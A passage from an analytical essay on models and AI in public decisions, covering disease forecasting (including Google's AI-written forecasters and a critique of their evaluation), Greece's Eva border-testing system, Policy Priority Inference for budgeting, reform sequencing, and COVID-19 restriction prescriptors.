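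Forecasting a whole season ahead is harder still. Before the winter of 2024–25, experts thought the flu peak would most likely be similar to the previous one or lower. The season turned out to be the first of high severity since 2017–18, according to CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025) compared experts with a model in Pennsylvania, and the experts did better on one forecast. They gave a 25% probability to the share of cases that one flu subtype, H3, eventually reached, while the model gave it 6%. Both gave a low probability to the actual peak in hospital admissions (5% from the experts and 7% from the model), which was more than three times as high as any in the three previous seasons.

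### Forecasting models that AI wrote

In 2025 Google researchers presented ERA, a system in which a language model writes forecasting programs, tests them and keeps improving the promising ones. The disease forecasts come from these programs rather than from the language model itself. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reported that ERA beat the COVID-19 ensemble for the 2024–25 season, with an average score of 26 against 29 (lower is better).

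*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) identifies a serious flaw in this test, which took place after the season had ended. Hospitals correct their figures for weeks, and ERA's programs used the corrected figures, whereas the hub's teams had to use the first, faulty ones. The two did equally well where the latest figure had hardly changed, but ERA's score was 31% better where it had changed by more than a quarter. Forecasts dated 28 December, in the middle of the holidays, accounted for 28% of the total difference. Bracher and Funk concluded that the late corrections explained virtually all of the 11% improvement.

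Google then entered its system in the hubs live for the 2025–26 season, where it had the same faulty data as everyone else. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of AI-written models matched or beat CDC's ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and RSV. The public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19 belong to Nicholas Reich, who co-authored the paper and, as Google Research (2026) disclosed, consulted on the project. But Bracher and Funk, who had good reason to be sceptical, call the live performance convincing and accept that the system topped the rankings for all three diseases.

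This is good evidence that AI can now write forecasting software as well as experienced teams can. Hines and colleagues found that teams tended to improve with years of participation, and Google's system performed this well in its first season. But this was only one season, and relative performance changes a lot between seasons. Google's forecasts were also among those that CDC combined into its flu ensemble, so the comparison was not purely between AI and human work. The largest benefit may come in places with no modelling team, if they have data for a program to learn from.

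### Eva and the Greek border

Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 with far too few COVID-19 tests for everyone who arrived. From August to November, it used a system called Eva to choose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues built and evaluated Eva, and described the results in *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (2021). Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system acts, observes the result and adjusts what it does next.

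Before arriving, travellers gave their place of origin, age and sex on a form. Eva grouped them into types and used recent test results to estimate how common infection was in each. It then assigned the next day's tests, and border staff took the swabs. Results came back within about two days, and Eva used them to update its estimates.

Eva gave extra weight to groups about which it had little data, because their true infection rate could be above the highest known rate. Suppose 8 of 400 travellers from one country tested positive, a rate of 2%, and none of 10 from another did. If 5% of travellers from the second country were infected, there would still be a 60% chance of finding no case among those 10, and sending every test to the first group would be a mistake. Eva also allowed for tests still in the laboratory, so that it didn't send too many to the same group. The fraud model that kept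 sending reviewers to the North had no such correction.

Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have found, so random testing would have needed 85% more tests to match it. At the height of the travel season, this rose to between two and four times as many. Eva also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as testing based on each country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests, because those figures poorly predicted infection among travellers.

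These ratios are estimates from a model of what would have happened, since Greece did not run Eva and random testing side by side. The researchers also evaluated their own system, and finding an infected traveller is only a step towards preventing an outbreak. But the estimates use test results from travellers Eva selected, so they are firmer than most claims of savings from fraud detection.

Eva was only partly decision support. People set the number of tests, the information on the form and the aim, but the system chose which passengers to swab, which is decision automation. Eva also estimated infection rates for the officials who set entry rules for each country, which is decision support. Automating the choice of passengers is easier to defend than automating a benefit decision, because a wrong choice usually meant a swab and a short wait for the traveller. The same family of methods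 can address much larger choices, such as when to impose restrictions. *A dynamic approach to support outbreak management using reinforcement learning* (Kao, Chu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt at this in a simulation of four Japanese regions.

### When a warning justifies action

A minister who receives a forecast of a 7% chance of an outbreak still has to decide whether to act. One simple rule is to act when the expected loss from doing nothing exceeds the cost of acting. If *p* is the probability of an outbreak, *L* the loss that acting would avoid, and *C* the cost of acting, then acting is worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/*L*.

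If a vaccination campaign costs €2 million and would avoid a loss of €40 million, the threshold for acting is a 2/40, or 5%, chance of that loss. Over 20 warnings at exactly 5%, the ministry would spend €40 million and on average prevent one €40 million loss, so it would break even. The other 19 campaigns would look like a waste of money afterwards, even though the rule was sound.

Accountants can calculate the price of vaccine and staff overtime, and epidemiologists can estimate how many cases the campaign would prevent, but much of the rest is a value judgement. Suppose the €40 million consists of €10 million in hospital care and ten deaths, which the ministry values at €3 million each. If it valued each death at €1 million, the avoided loss would be €20 million and the threshold 10%. The 7% forecast would then justify action under the first valuation but not the second. The threshold also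 depends on whether the ministry counts costs to other people. If it also closes a market and traders lose €2 million, including their loss doubles the threshold.

The rule also works only if the model's probabilities are reliable. If a model puts the chance of an outbreak at 3%, but outbreaks follow 8% of such warnings, the ministry will wait when it should act. Many flu models are overconfident, which makes this a practical problem.

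Officials usually have options between a full response and doing nothing. At a probability of 4%, the ministry would wait under the rule, with an expected loss of €1.6 million. Suppose a team could establish for €50,000 whether the outbreak is real. The ministry would pay for the team every time and for the campaign only 4% of the time, an expected €130,000 in total. Even if the delay halved the benefit of the campaign, the expected cost, including losses from the outbreak, would be €930,000. Inexpensive checks are therefore worthwhile even for signals much too weak to justify a campaign, and this is a good reason to employ analysts to check signals by phone.

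### Verification, false alarms and blind spots

The government asked to verify a signal may have reasons to deny it, since news of an outbreak can stop tourism and trade. The International Health Regulations allow WHO to use unofficial sources, and to share information about a serious risk if a government refuses to cooperate. Unofficial sources are more useful when analysts also have independent contacts in the area. A newspaper report copied from another doesn't confirm it, and automated translation can make one rumour look like reports from ten countries.

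Those who raise an alarm often suffer for it, whether or not the alarm was false. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many countries stopped flights from southern Africa within days, although the variant was already spreading elsewhere. A government that expects this treatment will be slower to report next time. Compensating people for lost income, such as farmers who must destroy their poultry, would shift more of the cost to the people the warning protects. It would also make officials count costs that they can overlook when they use the threshold formula.

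Places with missing data can look healthier than they are. In the week of CDC's February forecast, 26 states had complete figures from fewer than 80% of their hospitals. The gaps are wider in poorer countries, where a village without a clinic, a newspaper or a good internet connection may produce no signal at all. WHO's African office has launched a platform, PDX, that combines risk scores, climate data, laboratory trends and media tracking, and lets officials question an AI assistant about them. NewsGhana's *From data to decisions* reports that epidemiologists are to stay central to interpreting the results, but that countries often have uneven analytical capacity. Maps should show places with too little data as unknown, and part of the AI budget might do more good if spent on laboratories there.

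Collecting more data about people would fill some gaps but reduce their privacy. A weekly count of flu searches in a region identifies nobody, but a record of one person's searches or movements could reveal an illness, a pregnancy or an affair. Governments may also put data to new uses after collecting it. Singapore's government had promised to use data from its COVID-19 contact-tracing app only to trace contacts, but acknowledged in January 2021 that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations. It then passed a law limiting that use to serious crimes. Health agencies should set such limits, and a date for deleting the data, before an emergency. If people fear that a test result or a form will reach the police or the immigration office, some will avoid the clinic, and the system will miss the cases that are most important to detect.

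## Ranking policy priorities with models of spending and outcomes

A finance minister deciding whether vaccination should get money ahead of roads has to compare programmes that do different kinds of good. A measles forecast can help a health ministry decide whether to vaccinate this month, but it doesn't help with that comparison. Some researchers have built models to rank such programmes, and the United Nations has tried one of them with governments in Latin America.

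### What a ranking needs

To rank policies, a government needs a list of options, predictions of what each would achieve, a budget, and weights for its goals. Suppose it is choosing between clinics, roads and school meals, and its analysts score each option from 0 to 10 for its effect on health and again for its effect on jobs. If the weight on health is *w*, the weight on jobs is 1 − *w*.

| Programme | Health | Jobs | Weighted total |
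|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 9 | 2 | 2 + 7*w* |
| Roads | 3 | 8 | 8 − 5*w* |
| School meals | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Roads come first if *w* is below 0.4, school meals if it is between 0.4 and about 0.57, and clinics if it is higher. Ministers who accept the same scores could therefore choose different programmes if they set *w* differently.

Better data improve the scores. Suppose a new study finds that clinics create more jobs than the analysts thought, and their jobs score rises from 2 to 4. Clinics now lead whenever *w* is above 0.4, and school meals no longer rank first alone at any weight. A minister who uses a weight of 0.5 should switch from school meals to clinics. But the study cannot show whether 0.5 is the right weight, or whether she should be the one to choose it.

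Costs can matter as much as scores. Suppose the government has €100 million, and roads would cost all of it, clinics €60 million and school meals €40 million. With the original scores, clinics and school meals together would score 15 on health and 8 on jobs, against 3 and 8 for roads, so roads would rank below the pair at any weight on health above zero.

This calculation assumes that the effects of different programmes can be added together. But a new road may help patients reach a clinic, or bring traffic that makes children ill. A model that ranks many programmes at once therefore has to represent how they affect each other.

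### Cost-effectiveness in health

Health economists use a simpler method, which ranks programmes by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), equivalent to one year of life in full health. If a vaccination programme costs €2 million and gains 400 QALYs, and a cancer drug costs the same but gains 40, the vaccination programme costs €5,000 per QALY and the drug €50,000. To gain the most QALYs from its budget, a health service would fund the vaccination programme first and continue down the list until the money ran out. NICE, the body that assesses new medicines for England's health service, compares cost per QALY in this way but also considers other factors.

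The method has better evidence behind it than most rankings, because clinical trials often measure what a treatment does, but there are few trials of land registries or anti-corruption offices. It also depends on weights, since someone has to decide how much worse a year in constant pain is than a year in full health. And it can't compare a vaccine with a road until the government decides how many jobs are worth one quality-adjusted life year (QALY).

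### How Policy Priority Inference works

Policy Priority Inference (PPI) is an attempt to compare programmes across all of government. Castañeda, Chávez-Juárez and Guerrero (2018) presented the first version in *How do governments determine policy priorities?* In *Policy priority inference*, Guerrero and Castañeda (2020) adapted it to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that United Nations members set themselves for 2030.

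The model simulates a government that wants to improve many development indicators, such as school attendance or air quality. Each indicator is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Some are "instrumental", meaning that a government programme exists to improve them. Others, such as GDP per head, are "collateral", meaning that no single programme controls them.

In each simulated period, the government divides money among the programmes, and the official in charge of each one decides how much to spend on its purpose. Some indicators then improve, and the government divides the money again. For a single indicator, the change is:

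*I*′ = *I* + *α* × (*T* − *I*) × *ξ*

Here *I* is the indicator's current value, *I*′ its value in the next period and *T* the government's goal. The growth factor *α*, between 0 and 1, stands for everything the model leaves out, such as the actions of firms and households. The variable *ξ* is 1 if the indicator improves in that period and 0 if it doesn't. With an *α* of 0.1, a current value of 0.5 and a goal of 0.8, a successful period raises the indicator by 0.03.

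The probability of success, *γ*, depends on money and on the other indicators:

*γ* = (*α* + *C*/*M*) ÷ (*α* + e^(−*S*/*g*))

*C* is the money that the official actually spends on the programme, and *M* is the largest allocation any programme receives in that period. *S* is the total spillover from other indicators, *g* is the average share of the original gaps still open, and e is the constant 2.718. Suppose *α* is 0.1, a programme gets half as much as the best-funded one, and its official uses 80% of the money properly. *C*/*M* is then 0.4. Without spillovers, the probability of success is 0.5/1.1, or 45%. If the official used all the money properly, it would be 55%.

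Spillovers come from a network of links between indicators. For indicator *j*, the total is:

*S*ⱼ = Σᵢ Δ*I*ᵢ × *A*ᵢⱼ

Δ*I*ᵢ is the latest change in indicator *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from *i* to *j*, which is positive for a synergy and negative for a trade-off. If progress elsewhere lowers e^(−*S*/*g*) from 1 to 0.8, the official who uses 80% of his money has a 56% chance of success, slightly better than an honest colleague without spillovers. Castañeda and colleagues deliberately included this problem in the model because good results in neighbouring fields can hide an official's poor performance.

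The benefit that an official gets, *F*, is:

*F* = *R* × *C*/*P* + (1 − *θτ*) × (*P* − *C*)/*P*

*P* is the programme's allocation, so *C*/*P* is the share that the official uses properly and (*P* − *C*)/*P* is the share he diverts. Diversion includes laziness and favours to friends as well as theft. *R* is the change in his indicator divided by the total size of the changes in all indicators. *θ* is 1 if the government catches him and 0 otherwise. The strength of the rule of law, *τ*, determines how much of the gain he loses if caught. Officials learn by trial, diverting more money if doing so raised *F* last time and less if it lowered *F*.

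The probability of getting caught is:

*λ* = *φ* ÷ (1 + e^(−*D*))

The quality of monitoring, *φ*, runs from 0 to 1. *D* compares what an official diverts with what others divert, and runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Even with perfect monitoring, the government catches the worst offender only 62% of the time and the official who diverts least 38% of the time. Detection still matters a great deal, because the reward for good work, *R*, is very small. It averages less than 0.01 in a version of the model with 141 indicators, whereas an undetected official who diverts everything gets a benefit of 1.

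Finally, the government divides its money by this rule:

*P* = *q* ÷ Σ*q*, where *q* = *G*^(1 + *H*)

*G* is the gap between the goal and the indicator, rescaled so that the smallest gap is 0 and the largest is 1. *H* is the programme's record of detected diversion, rescaled in the same way, and Σ*q* is the sum of *q* across all programmes. Suppose three programmes have gaps of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and only the third has a bad record, with an *H* of 1. Their values of *q* are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so they get 57%, 29% and 14% of the money. However, the programme with the largest gap never loses money for diversion, because 1 raised to any power is 1.

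The rule reflects a common belief that the areas furthest behind hold back the rest. Guerrero and Castañeda report that other formulas based on the same belief give similar results. A government that wanted to spend money where it would achieve the most would need a different rule.

The model also has implicit weights. The simulated government tries to minimise Σ(*T* − *I*)², the sum of the squared gaps, in which every indicator counts equally. If health has 12 indicators and jobs have four, with similar gaps, this is much the same as giving health a weight *w* of 0.75. So adding indicators on a subject, or setting a more ambitious goal for it, raises its priority.

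Guerrero and Castañeda's *Government Expenditure and Sustainable Development Prioritization*, written for a 2023 report by the United Nations' economic and social department (UN DESA), describes agent-based modelling, the kind of simulation that PPI uses, as a type of artificial intelligence. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) used the same label in *Supercharging sustainable development with a new Policy Priority Tool from the Turing* (2020). Others may dispute the label, because people wrote the rules by which the simulated officials adjust to results, and economists used such simulations long before the current interest in AI. PPI is decision support when it estimates how long a goal will take, and decision augmentation when it lists programmes that should get more money.

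### Fitting the model to Mexico

The 2020 application used 141 Mexican indicators for 2006 to 2016, of which 91 were instrumental. The researchers started the simulation at the 2006 values and treated the 2016 values as the government's goals. They adjusted each *α* until all the simulated indicators reached their final values at the same time. Then they looked for the number of simulated periods that made the indicators fluctuate about as much as the real ones, which let them convert periods into years. Because chance affects each run, they ran the simulation many times and averaged the allocations to get the "inferred" priorities that give the method its name.

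To look ahead, they started from the 2016 values, took new goals from Mexico's 2019–2024 development plan, and kept the growth factors and the network unchanged. They could then change the simulation's budget and see how much sooner or later the indicators reached their goals.

When the model could move money freely, reaching the goals took more than ten years on average, although the plan covered six. It took nearly two years longer with spending fixed in the proportions of the 2019 budget than with spending fixed in the proportions the model had produced. Climate action got less than 1% of the 2019 budget and more than 10% in the model. This comparison is rough, because *P* measures extra effort relative to what a programme has received in the past, not a sum of money. The budget data also included routine costs, such as running existing hospitals, so Guerrero and Castañeda described the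 exercise as exploratory.

### Accelerators and transfers

An "accelerator" is a policy area where extra money also speeds up progress elsewhere. To look for accelerators, the 2020 study took 10% of the budget of every instrumental indicator and shared it equally among a chosen set. With 91 indicators there are 2⁹¹ possible sets, far too many to test, so the study used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best sets found so far. The resulting set of 34 indicators saved an average of 2.25 months, while the 54 indicators with the most helpful links in the network saved 1.29 months.

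The model did better than the simple method, but neither saved much time when the average goal was more than ten years away. Of the 34 accelerators, 14 had links that were harmful overall. Network diagrams alone are a poor guide to spending, because a well-connected programme may waste its money and every programme that gains funding takes it from others.

A later version, in *Accelerators and Systemic Bottlenecks* (Guerrero and Castañeda, 2024), used Mexican spending data and a different test. It raised spending on one SDG target at a time and left the other budgets unchanged. A target counted as an accelerator if the extra spending helped the other targets, and as a bottleneck if removing its funding held them back. The study found 33 accelerators and 20 bottlenecks among 76 targets. UN DESA puts the number of targets at 75, and names access to sexual and reproductive health care and the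 reduction of corruption as the two most influential. Neither the size of a target's budget nor its position in the network predicted how well it did.

With 33 of 75 targets (44%) on the list, a finance minister still has to do most of the choosing. The later test also ignores where the extra money comes from. In 2020, Guerrero and Castañeda had themselves objected to judging an accelerator without considering the programmes that lose funds. Additional money for the 33 targets might do wider good, which is useful to know when revenue rises, but they may be a poor choice if the money comes from another programme on the list.

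*Subnational Development and Fiscal Federalism* (2024), a chapter of Guerrero and Castañeda's book on PPI, studies how Mexico's federal government divides money among the 32 states. A legal formula, which the government justifies as compensation for poverty, sets certain transfers each year. Using 103 indicators for each state, the chapter estimates that a different division could bring substantial gains, but the best division changes sharply with the goal. A state might gain money if the government prioritised reducing poverty and lose money if it prioritised clean energy.

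Rankings also differ from country to country. According to UN DESA, extra spending in an average Latin American country had its largest effect on climate action and its smallest on jobs and growth. In an average Western country, it had its largest effect on gender equality and its smallest on poverty. Where more money achieves little, the cause may be bad infrastructure or a badly designed programme. PPI can show signs of such problems, but it assumes that existing programmes continue and cannot show how to redesign them.

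### Problems with the data, and the authors' replies

Governments record spending by ministry and programme, whereas indicators measure outcomes such as child deaths. The two are hard to match because a programme may serve several goals and an outcome may depend on several programmes. The Global Initiative for Fiscal Transparency says every government needs to address this mismatch. Mexico's finance ministry had linked its budget to the 17 SDGs, but not to individual indicators, so the 2020 study divided each goal's money equally among its indicators. If a goal has ten indicators and 10 billion pesos, each gets 1 billion, even if nine-tenths of the money went to hospitals. Guerrero and Castañeda acknowledge the problem and want governments to label their spending in more detail, perhaps with the help of AI. Until they do, results for a whole goal deserve more trust than results for a single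 indicator.

The data also cover only eleven years, so each indicator has at most ten yearly changes. Some of these were estimates, because Mexico's poverty figures appear only every second year. The *Introduction* to Guerrero and Castañeda's book argues that such short series rule out regression and machine learning when there may be hundreds of indicators. The book makes up for the lack of data with theory, by specifying how governments and officials behave.

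This is a good reason to try another method, but it doesn't show that the method works. The less data a model has, the more its results depend on its assumptions. PPI's match with the past is weak evidence because the researchers adjusted the growth factors to produce it. They have offered other checks, such as showing that simulated budgets, like real ones, mostly change a little and occasionally a lot. That supports the model's account of how governments move money, but is little evidence of what the money achieves. A stronger test would compare the model's predictions with data from years the researchers didn't use. Mexico's plan ended in 2024, so someone could now check which indicators came close to their goals and whether the model had put them in roughly the right order.

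The network is even harder to estimate. With 141 indicators there are 19,740 possible one-way links, and only ten yearly changes to estimate them from. The researchers used a statistical method designed to keep few links, and experts removed those they thought were false. Guerrero and Castañeda acknowledge that there is no agreed best method. They also stress that a link does not represent a cause and means only that progress in one area is more or less likely when there is progress in another.

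That reply is reasonable for describing the past. But when the simulation adds money to rural schools and a link then raises employment, it treats that link as causal. If schools and jobs had improved together only because the economy was growing, the model would show a benefit from the extra money that would not occur in Mexico. Analysts could run the simulation with several plausible networks and keep only the accelerators that appear in most of them.

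Inferring the government's goals from the 2016 values causes a different problem, because the government then always succeeds. Guerrero and Castañeda admit in *Quantifying the Coherence of Development Policy Priorities* (2019) that this assumption is "not ideal", but argue that it distorts less than reading priorities directly from the indicators. They add in the 2020 study that the assumption rules out judging past governments, and that they need it mainly to calibrate the model.

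The study nevertheless ranks fighting organised crime as the lowest priority from 2006 to 2016, and describes this as consistent with the rise in violence. But in December 2006 Mexico's president sent the army against the drug cartels, in a campaign that lasted for years. If an indicator hardly improved, the gap between its first and last values is small, and the allocation rule assigns it little money. The model therefore has difficulty distinguishing a government that neglected a problem from one that tried hard and failed.

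The goals were also imperfect. Only 67 of the 234 objectives in Mexico's plan had indicators, and many of these did not match the indicators in the model. The researchers used growth rates to set the missing goals. If a goal requires 50% growth, an indicator at 0.6 has to reach 0.9, but one at 0.04 has to reach only 0.06. The area in much worse condition then has a smaller gap to close and gets less money. Guerrero and Castañeda warn that this method makes their estimates of how long it takes to reach the goals too optimistic, and they advise working with officials to set goals directly. They also want users to treat the results as a rough order of priorities and combine them with expert knowledge.

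### What governments did with the results

PPI has reached more governments than most academic models. Its developers report more than ten projects with UNDP. UN DESA reports that local and national governments have used it and that some made it part of their planning or assessment, which could mean anything from a chapter in a report to a changed budget.

In Mexico, UNDP's national office adapted and piloted the model in 2019, according to Local2030, a United Nations network for local action on the Sustainable Development Goals. Officials attended workshops and helped decide which indicators government programmes could influence, but the researchers could not obtain any goals from the federal government beyond those it had already published. They called the study an early proof of concept. UNDP's project coordinator in Mexico, Annabelle Sulmont, said the tool had the "potential" to make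 public spending more effective, UNDP reported.

In Colombia, PPI was one of several tools in a US$1.3 million programme to plan how the country would finance the SDGs. The Joint SDG Fund's *Evidence-based Final Narrative Report* (2023) gives the model's estimate that Colombia would meet 43% of the analysed indicators by 2030 and another 16% by 2040 if spending and programmes stayed the same. The rest would need more than 20 further years. These figures leave out indicators without enough historical data, including some for the health goal (UNDP, 2022).

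The programme showed its steering committee these estimates and new ones for a budget optimised by the model. It also identified which indicators responded to money. Then, in 2022, Colombia elected its first left-wing president, and government priorities changed more than they had in decades. By February 2023 the government had not fully implemented the financing strategy, and the Joint SDG Fund described its adoption by the new administration as a challenge, although officials were favourable in interviews. The report rates the programme above expectations, mainly for the quality and novelty of its tools. INFF's *The Sustainable Development Goals in Bogotá DC* (2022) also applies the model to the capital and makes recommendations to decision makers.

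UN DESA names Public Health Wales among the agencies that have used PPI but does not describe what the agency did with the results.

The accounts from Mexico and Colombia are good evidence that officials took an interest in the model, but only weak evidence that it changed what they funded. The savings of months or years were calculated by comparing simulations. None of the findings described here compares the health, incomes or safety of people whose governments used PPI with those of people whose governments did not.

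Such a comparison would be possible in a country like Mexico. UNDP could offer the analysis to 16 of the 32 states, chosen at random, and give it to the others three years later. Researchers could first compare the states' budgets, within a year. If the 16 states hadn't moved money towards the programmes the model favoured, there would be no reason to expect the analysis to improve outcomes. If they had, it would take several more years to find out whether people were better off, and the answer would depend partly on which outcomes the researchers chose to measure.

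## Deciding which policy comes first

Policy Priority Inference suggests how to divide money among programmes that already exist. A government planning new reforms also has to decide which to start first. A ranking doesn't answer that question because it scores each reform on its own merits, while the value of completing a reform now depends on which others the government has already completed.

Some reforms are prerequisites for others, as the land registry was for the property tax. Others compete for the same staff. If two reforms each need the tax office's only team of programmers for a year, splitting the team finishes both after two years. Doing them one at a time finishes the first after one year and the second still after two. Early steps can also win or lose the support that later ones need. A fuel tax that enrages voters may end a whole transport programme, but voters might tolerate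 the same tax a year later if bus services improve first. The government can also use a small early step to learn whether a large one is worth taking.

### Three reforms in five years

Suppose a government completes one reform a year, and each reform's benefits start the year after completion. Reform A yields 10 units of benefit a year and reform B yields 6. Reform C, an identity register, yields 1, but once complete it multiplies the yields of A and B by *m*, perhaps because offices stop paying the same person twice. Ranking the reforms by their own yields would put the register last.

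| Year | Benefit with order A, B, C | Benefit with order A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 10*m* + 1 |
| 4 | 16*m* + 1 | 16*m* + 1 |
| 5 | 16*m* + 1 | 16*m* + 1 |
| Total | 28 + 32*m* | 13 + 42*m* |

The two orders differ only in the third year, when the government has either B or the register working alongside A. The register is the better second step if 10*m* + 1 is more than 16, that is, if *m* is more than 1.5. If *m* is 3, the total is 139 with the register second and 124 with B second. If *m* is 1, the register does nothing for the other reforms, and the totals are 55 and 60. Each of the other four possible orders does worse than at least one of these two.

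The best order therefore depends on *m*, which analysts can rarely estimate precisely from data. They would need to compare reform A's yield with and without a register in otherwise similar places. But a country that builds a register often modernises its tax offices and trains its staff in the same years, and any of these changes could raise A's yield. The links between indicators in Policy Priority Inference are hard to estimate for the same reason.

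The right order also depends on how long the register takes to build. If it takes two years instead of one, the register should come second only if *m* exceeds 2.1. A government that correctly estimated *m* at 2 but trusted an optimistic timetable would choose the wrong order.

Suppose instead that the register will be on time, but *m* is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Building the register second gives an average total of 97, against 92 for building it last. Both plans start with A, so the government can spend the first year trying the register in one district. If the trial reveals *m*, the government can choose the better order, which raises the average to 99.5. The trial is worth running if it reduces the total by less than 2.5.

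### How a computer searches through the orders

Ten reforms have 3,628,800 possible orders, and twenty have about 2.4 quintillion. *Dynamic programming* avoids checking them all by working backwards from the final year. Let *S* be the set of reforms complete at the start of a year, *r*(*S*) the benefit they yield that year, and *V*(*S*) the most that the government can gain from then on. Then:

*V*(*S*) = *r*(*S*) + max*ⱼ* *V*(*S* + *j*)

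Here *j* is any reform the government has not yet completed, and "max" means choosing the one that leads to the highest total. In the example with *m* at 3, all three reforms together yield 98 over the last two years. If the government starts the third year with A and B, it gains 16 that year and 98 afterwards, for a total of 114. If it starts with A and C, it gains 31 and then 98, for a total of 129. After A, it should therefore build the register (C). Twenty reforms give only about a million sets, which an ordinary computer can work through.

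This shortcut works only if the set contains everything about the past that affects the future. If voters forgive a fuel tax that comes after better buses but not one that comes before them, the analysts have to add the voters' mood to the description of each year, which increases the number of situations again.

Reinforcement learning, which Greece used to choose travellers for testing, can search for a good order by trial and error. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that the aim is to maximise the expected total of rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, and how much less is a value judgement about the future. For the three reforms, a program would run through the five years thousands of times and increasingly choose the steps that led to high totals. It doesn't have to examine every possible set, so it can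 handle larger problems, but it may miss the best order.

The trials have to take place in a simulation, because a country cannot repeat the same five years. Whoever builds the simulation has to supply *m*, and if they enter 3 when the true figure is 1.2, either method will find the wrong order. The simulation also has to be fast. *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a simplified climate model makes experiments on climate policy feasible but limits which policies they can explore. To avoid this, the researchers trained a neural network to imitate a detailed climate model at much greater speed.

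Ministers need not commit to the whole order of policies that a computer finds. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026), the policymaker recalculates the best plan at each date from the current state of the economy and carries out only the first step, so a five-year plan is mainly advice about what to do this year.

### Schedules of pandemic restrictions

The best-documented attempt to have AI prescribe a sequence of policies dates from the COVID-19 pandemic. In *From Prediction to Prescription* (2020), Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues described a system that proposed when to tighten or lift eight kinds of restriction, such as closing schools or limiting travel. Most of the team worked at Cognizant, an information technology company.

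The system had two parts. The first, a *predictor*, was a neural network trained on daily records of cases and restrictions in many countries. It estimated how fast cases would grow without restrictions, and reduced that growth according to the restrictions in force. If cases would otherwise grow by 20% a day and the restrictions cut the growth factor by a quarter, the next day's figure would be 1.2 × 0.75, or 0.9 times the current one. The network then used this result to predict the following day, and so on for 180 days.

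The second part, a *prescriptor*, chose the restrictions. Nobody knew the best ones, so the researchers had no correct answers to train it on. They instead used a genetic algorithm, the kind of search Guerrero and Castañeda used to look for accelerators. They started with 250 random networks and ran the search for 110 generations. Each network prescribed restrictions for 20 countries, and the predictor estimated the resulting cases.

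The researchers judged each network on two objectives, few cases and mild restrictions. This produced a trade-off curve of plans that no other plan in the search beat on both objectives. For Italy in May 2020, the plan at one end of the curve kept every restriction at its strictest, while the plan at the other end lifted them all and led to a predicted explosion of cases. A plan in the middle kept restrictions mostly on schools and workplaces. Officials would choose a plan from the curve, so the system's role was to help them decide.

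The measure of strictness itself contained a value judgement. It added up the levels of all eight restrictions as a stand-in for their economic cost, so closing every school counted as three points and closing public transport as two, regardless of the effect on families or businesses. The researchers had decided how much each restriction counted before officials chose between fewer cases and fewer points.

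In one test, the researchers trained the predictor on data up to 6 May 2020 and compared its forecasts with the next 14 days in 20 countries. On average, its total for a country was off by 42%, against 64% for a simple linear model. The predictor did better than the alternatives they tried, but 42% is a large error for a system that plans 180 days ahead. It also predicted far fewer cases than Italy had under its lockdown in March 2020. Miikkulainen and colleagues suggested that Italians may not yet have been following the rules strictly. They wrote that no government had yet made the system part of its decisions.

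The work led to a public contest, the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, which Cognizant sponsored. Teams predicted cases in the first phase, which began in November 2020, and the best teams prescribed restrictions in the second, according to Cognizant's *The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge*. *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (Meyerson, Francon and colleagues, 2024) reports that the contest attracted 102 teams from 23 countries. The teams submitted 169 prescriptors, covering 12 kinds of measure in 235 countries and regions.

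The winning team, Lozano, Garibo-i-Orts and colleagues, report in *Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19* that the 12 measures allow 7,776,000 combinations on any one day. Over 90 days, that makes about 10⁶²⁰ possible schedules for a single region. The team reduced the number by keeping each combination for at least 14 days, and it favoured plans with few changes because every change burdens society.

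A region can follow only one schedule at a time, so the organisers compared the prescriptors by running them all through the same predictor rather than in the real world. Meyerson and colleagues later used that predictor to combine and improve the 169 entries. They estimated that a decision-maker with a fixed limit on strictness would choose one of the resulting plans nearly 100% of the time.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the same predictor guided the search and graded the plans. A search through many plans tends to find those whose case numbers the predictor underestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans would each lead to 10,000 cases, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1,000 cases. The lowest prediction would typically be about 6,800 cases. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that errors can compound over time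 in the real world, and that they had not yet tried the system with officials.

Valencia came closest to using such a system. The winning team's coordinator, Nuria Oliver, was a commissioner in the regional president's office, and the team had worked with the government since March 2020, according to XPRIZE's *Pandemic Response Challenge*. During the wave of infections that began after Christmas 2020, Lozano and colleagues gave the government their forecasts, which they describe as very accurate and valuable. The forecasts were decision support, but the team could not check its prescriptor against real outcomes and listed developing it within the government as future work.

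The developers also write, in *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution* (Young, Francon and colleagues, 2023), that results from the contest informed decision-makers about school openings in Iceland in autumn 2021, but they don't describe what Iceland did differently. None of these accounts names a government that carried out a prescribed schedule.

The forecasts behind the schedules also had limits. Another team of entrants, in *Predicting infections in the Covid-19 pandemic* (2021), described the results of pandemic prediction as weak. In their slides, ITU's *Pandemic Resilience Use Case*, the original developers acknowledge that their system missed the omicron surge in December 2021. The predictor relied on learning from countries that a wave reached first, but omicron surged everywhere at once.

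Pandemic restrictions suit this method unusually well. Governments can reverse them, their effects on case numbers appear within weeks, and most of the world tried similar measures at the same time. A government choosing between a land registry and a school reform has none of these advantages. When Young and colleagues applied the method to land use, they left timing out of the calculation and assumed that each change happened all at once.

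### Subsidies before carbon prices

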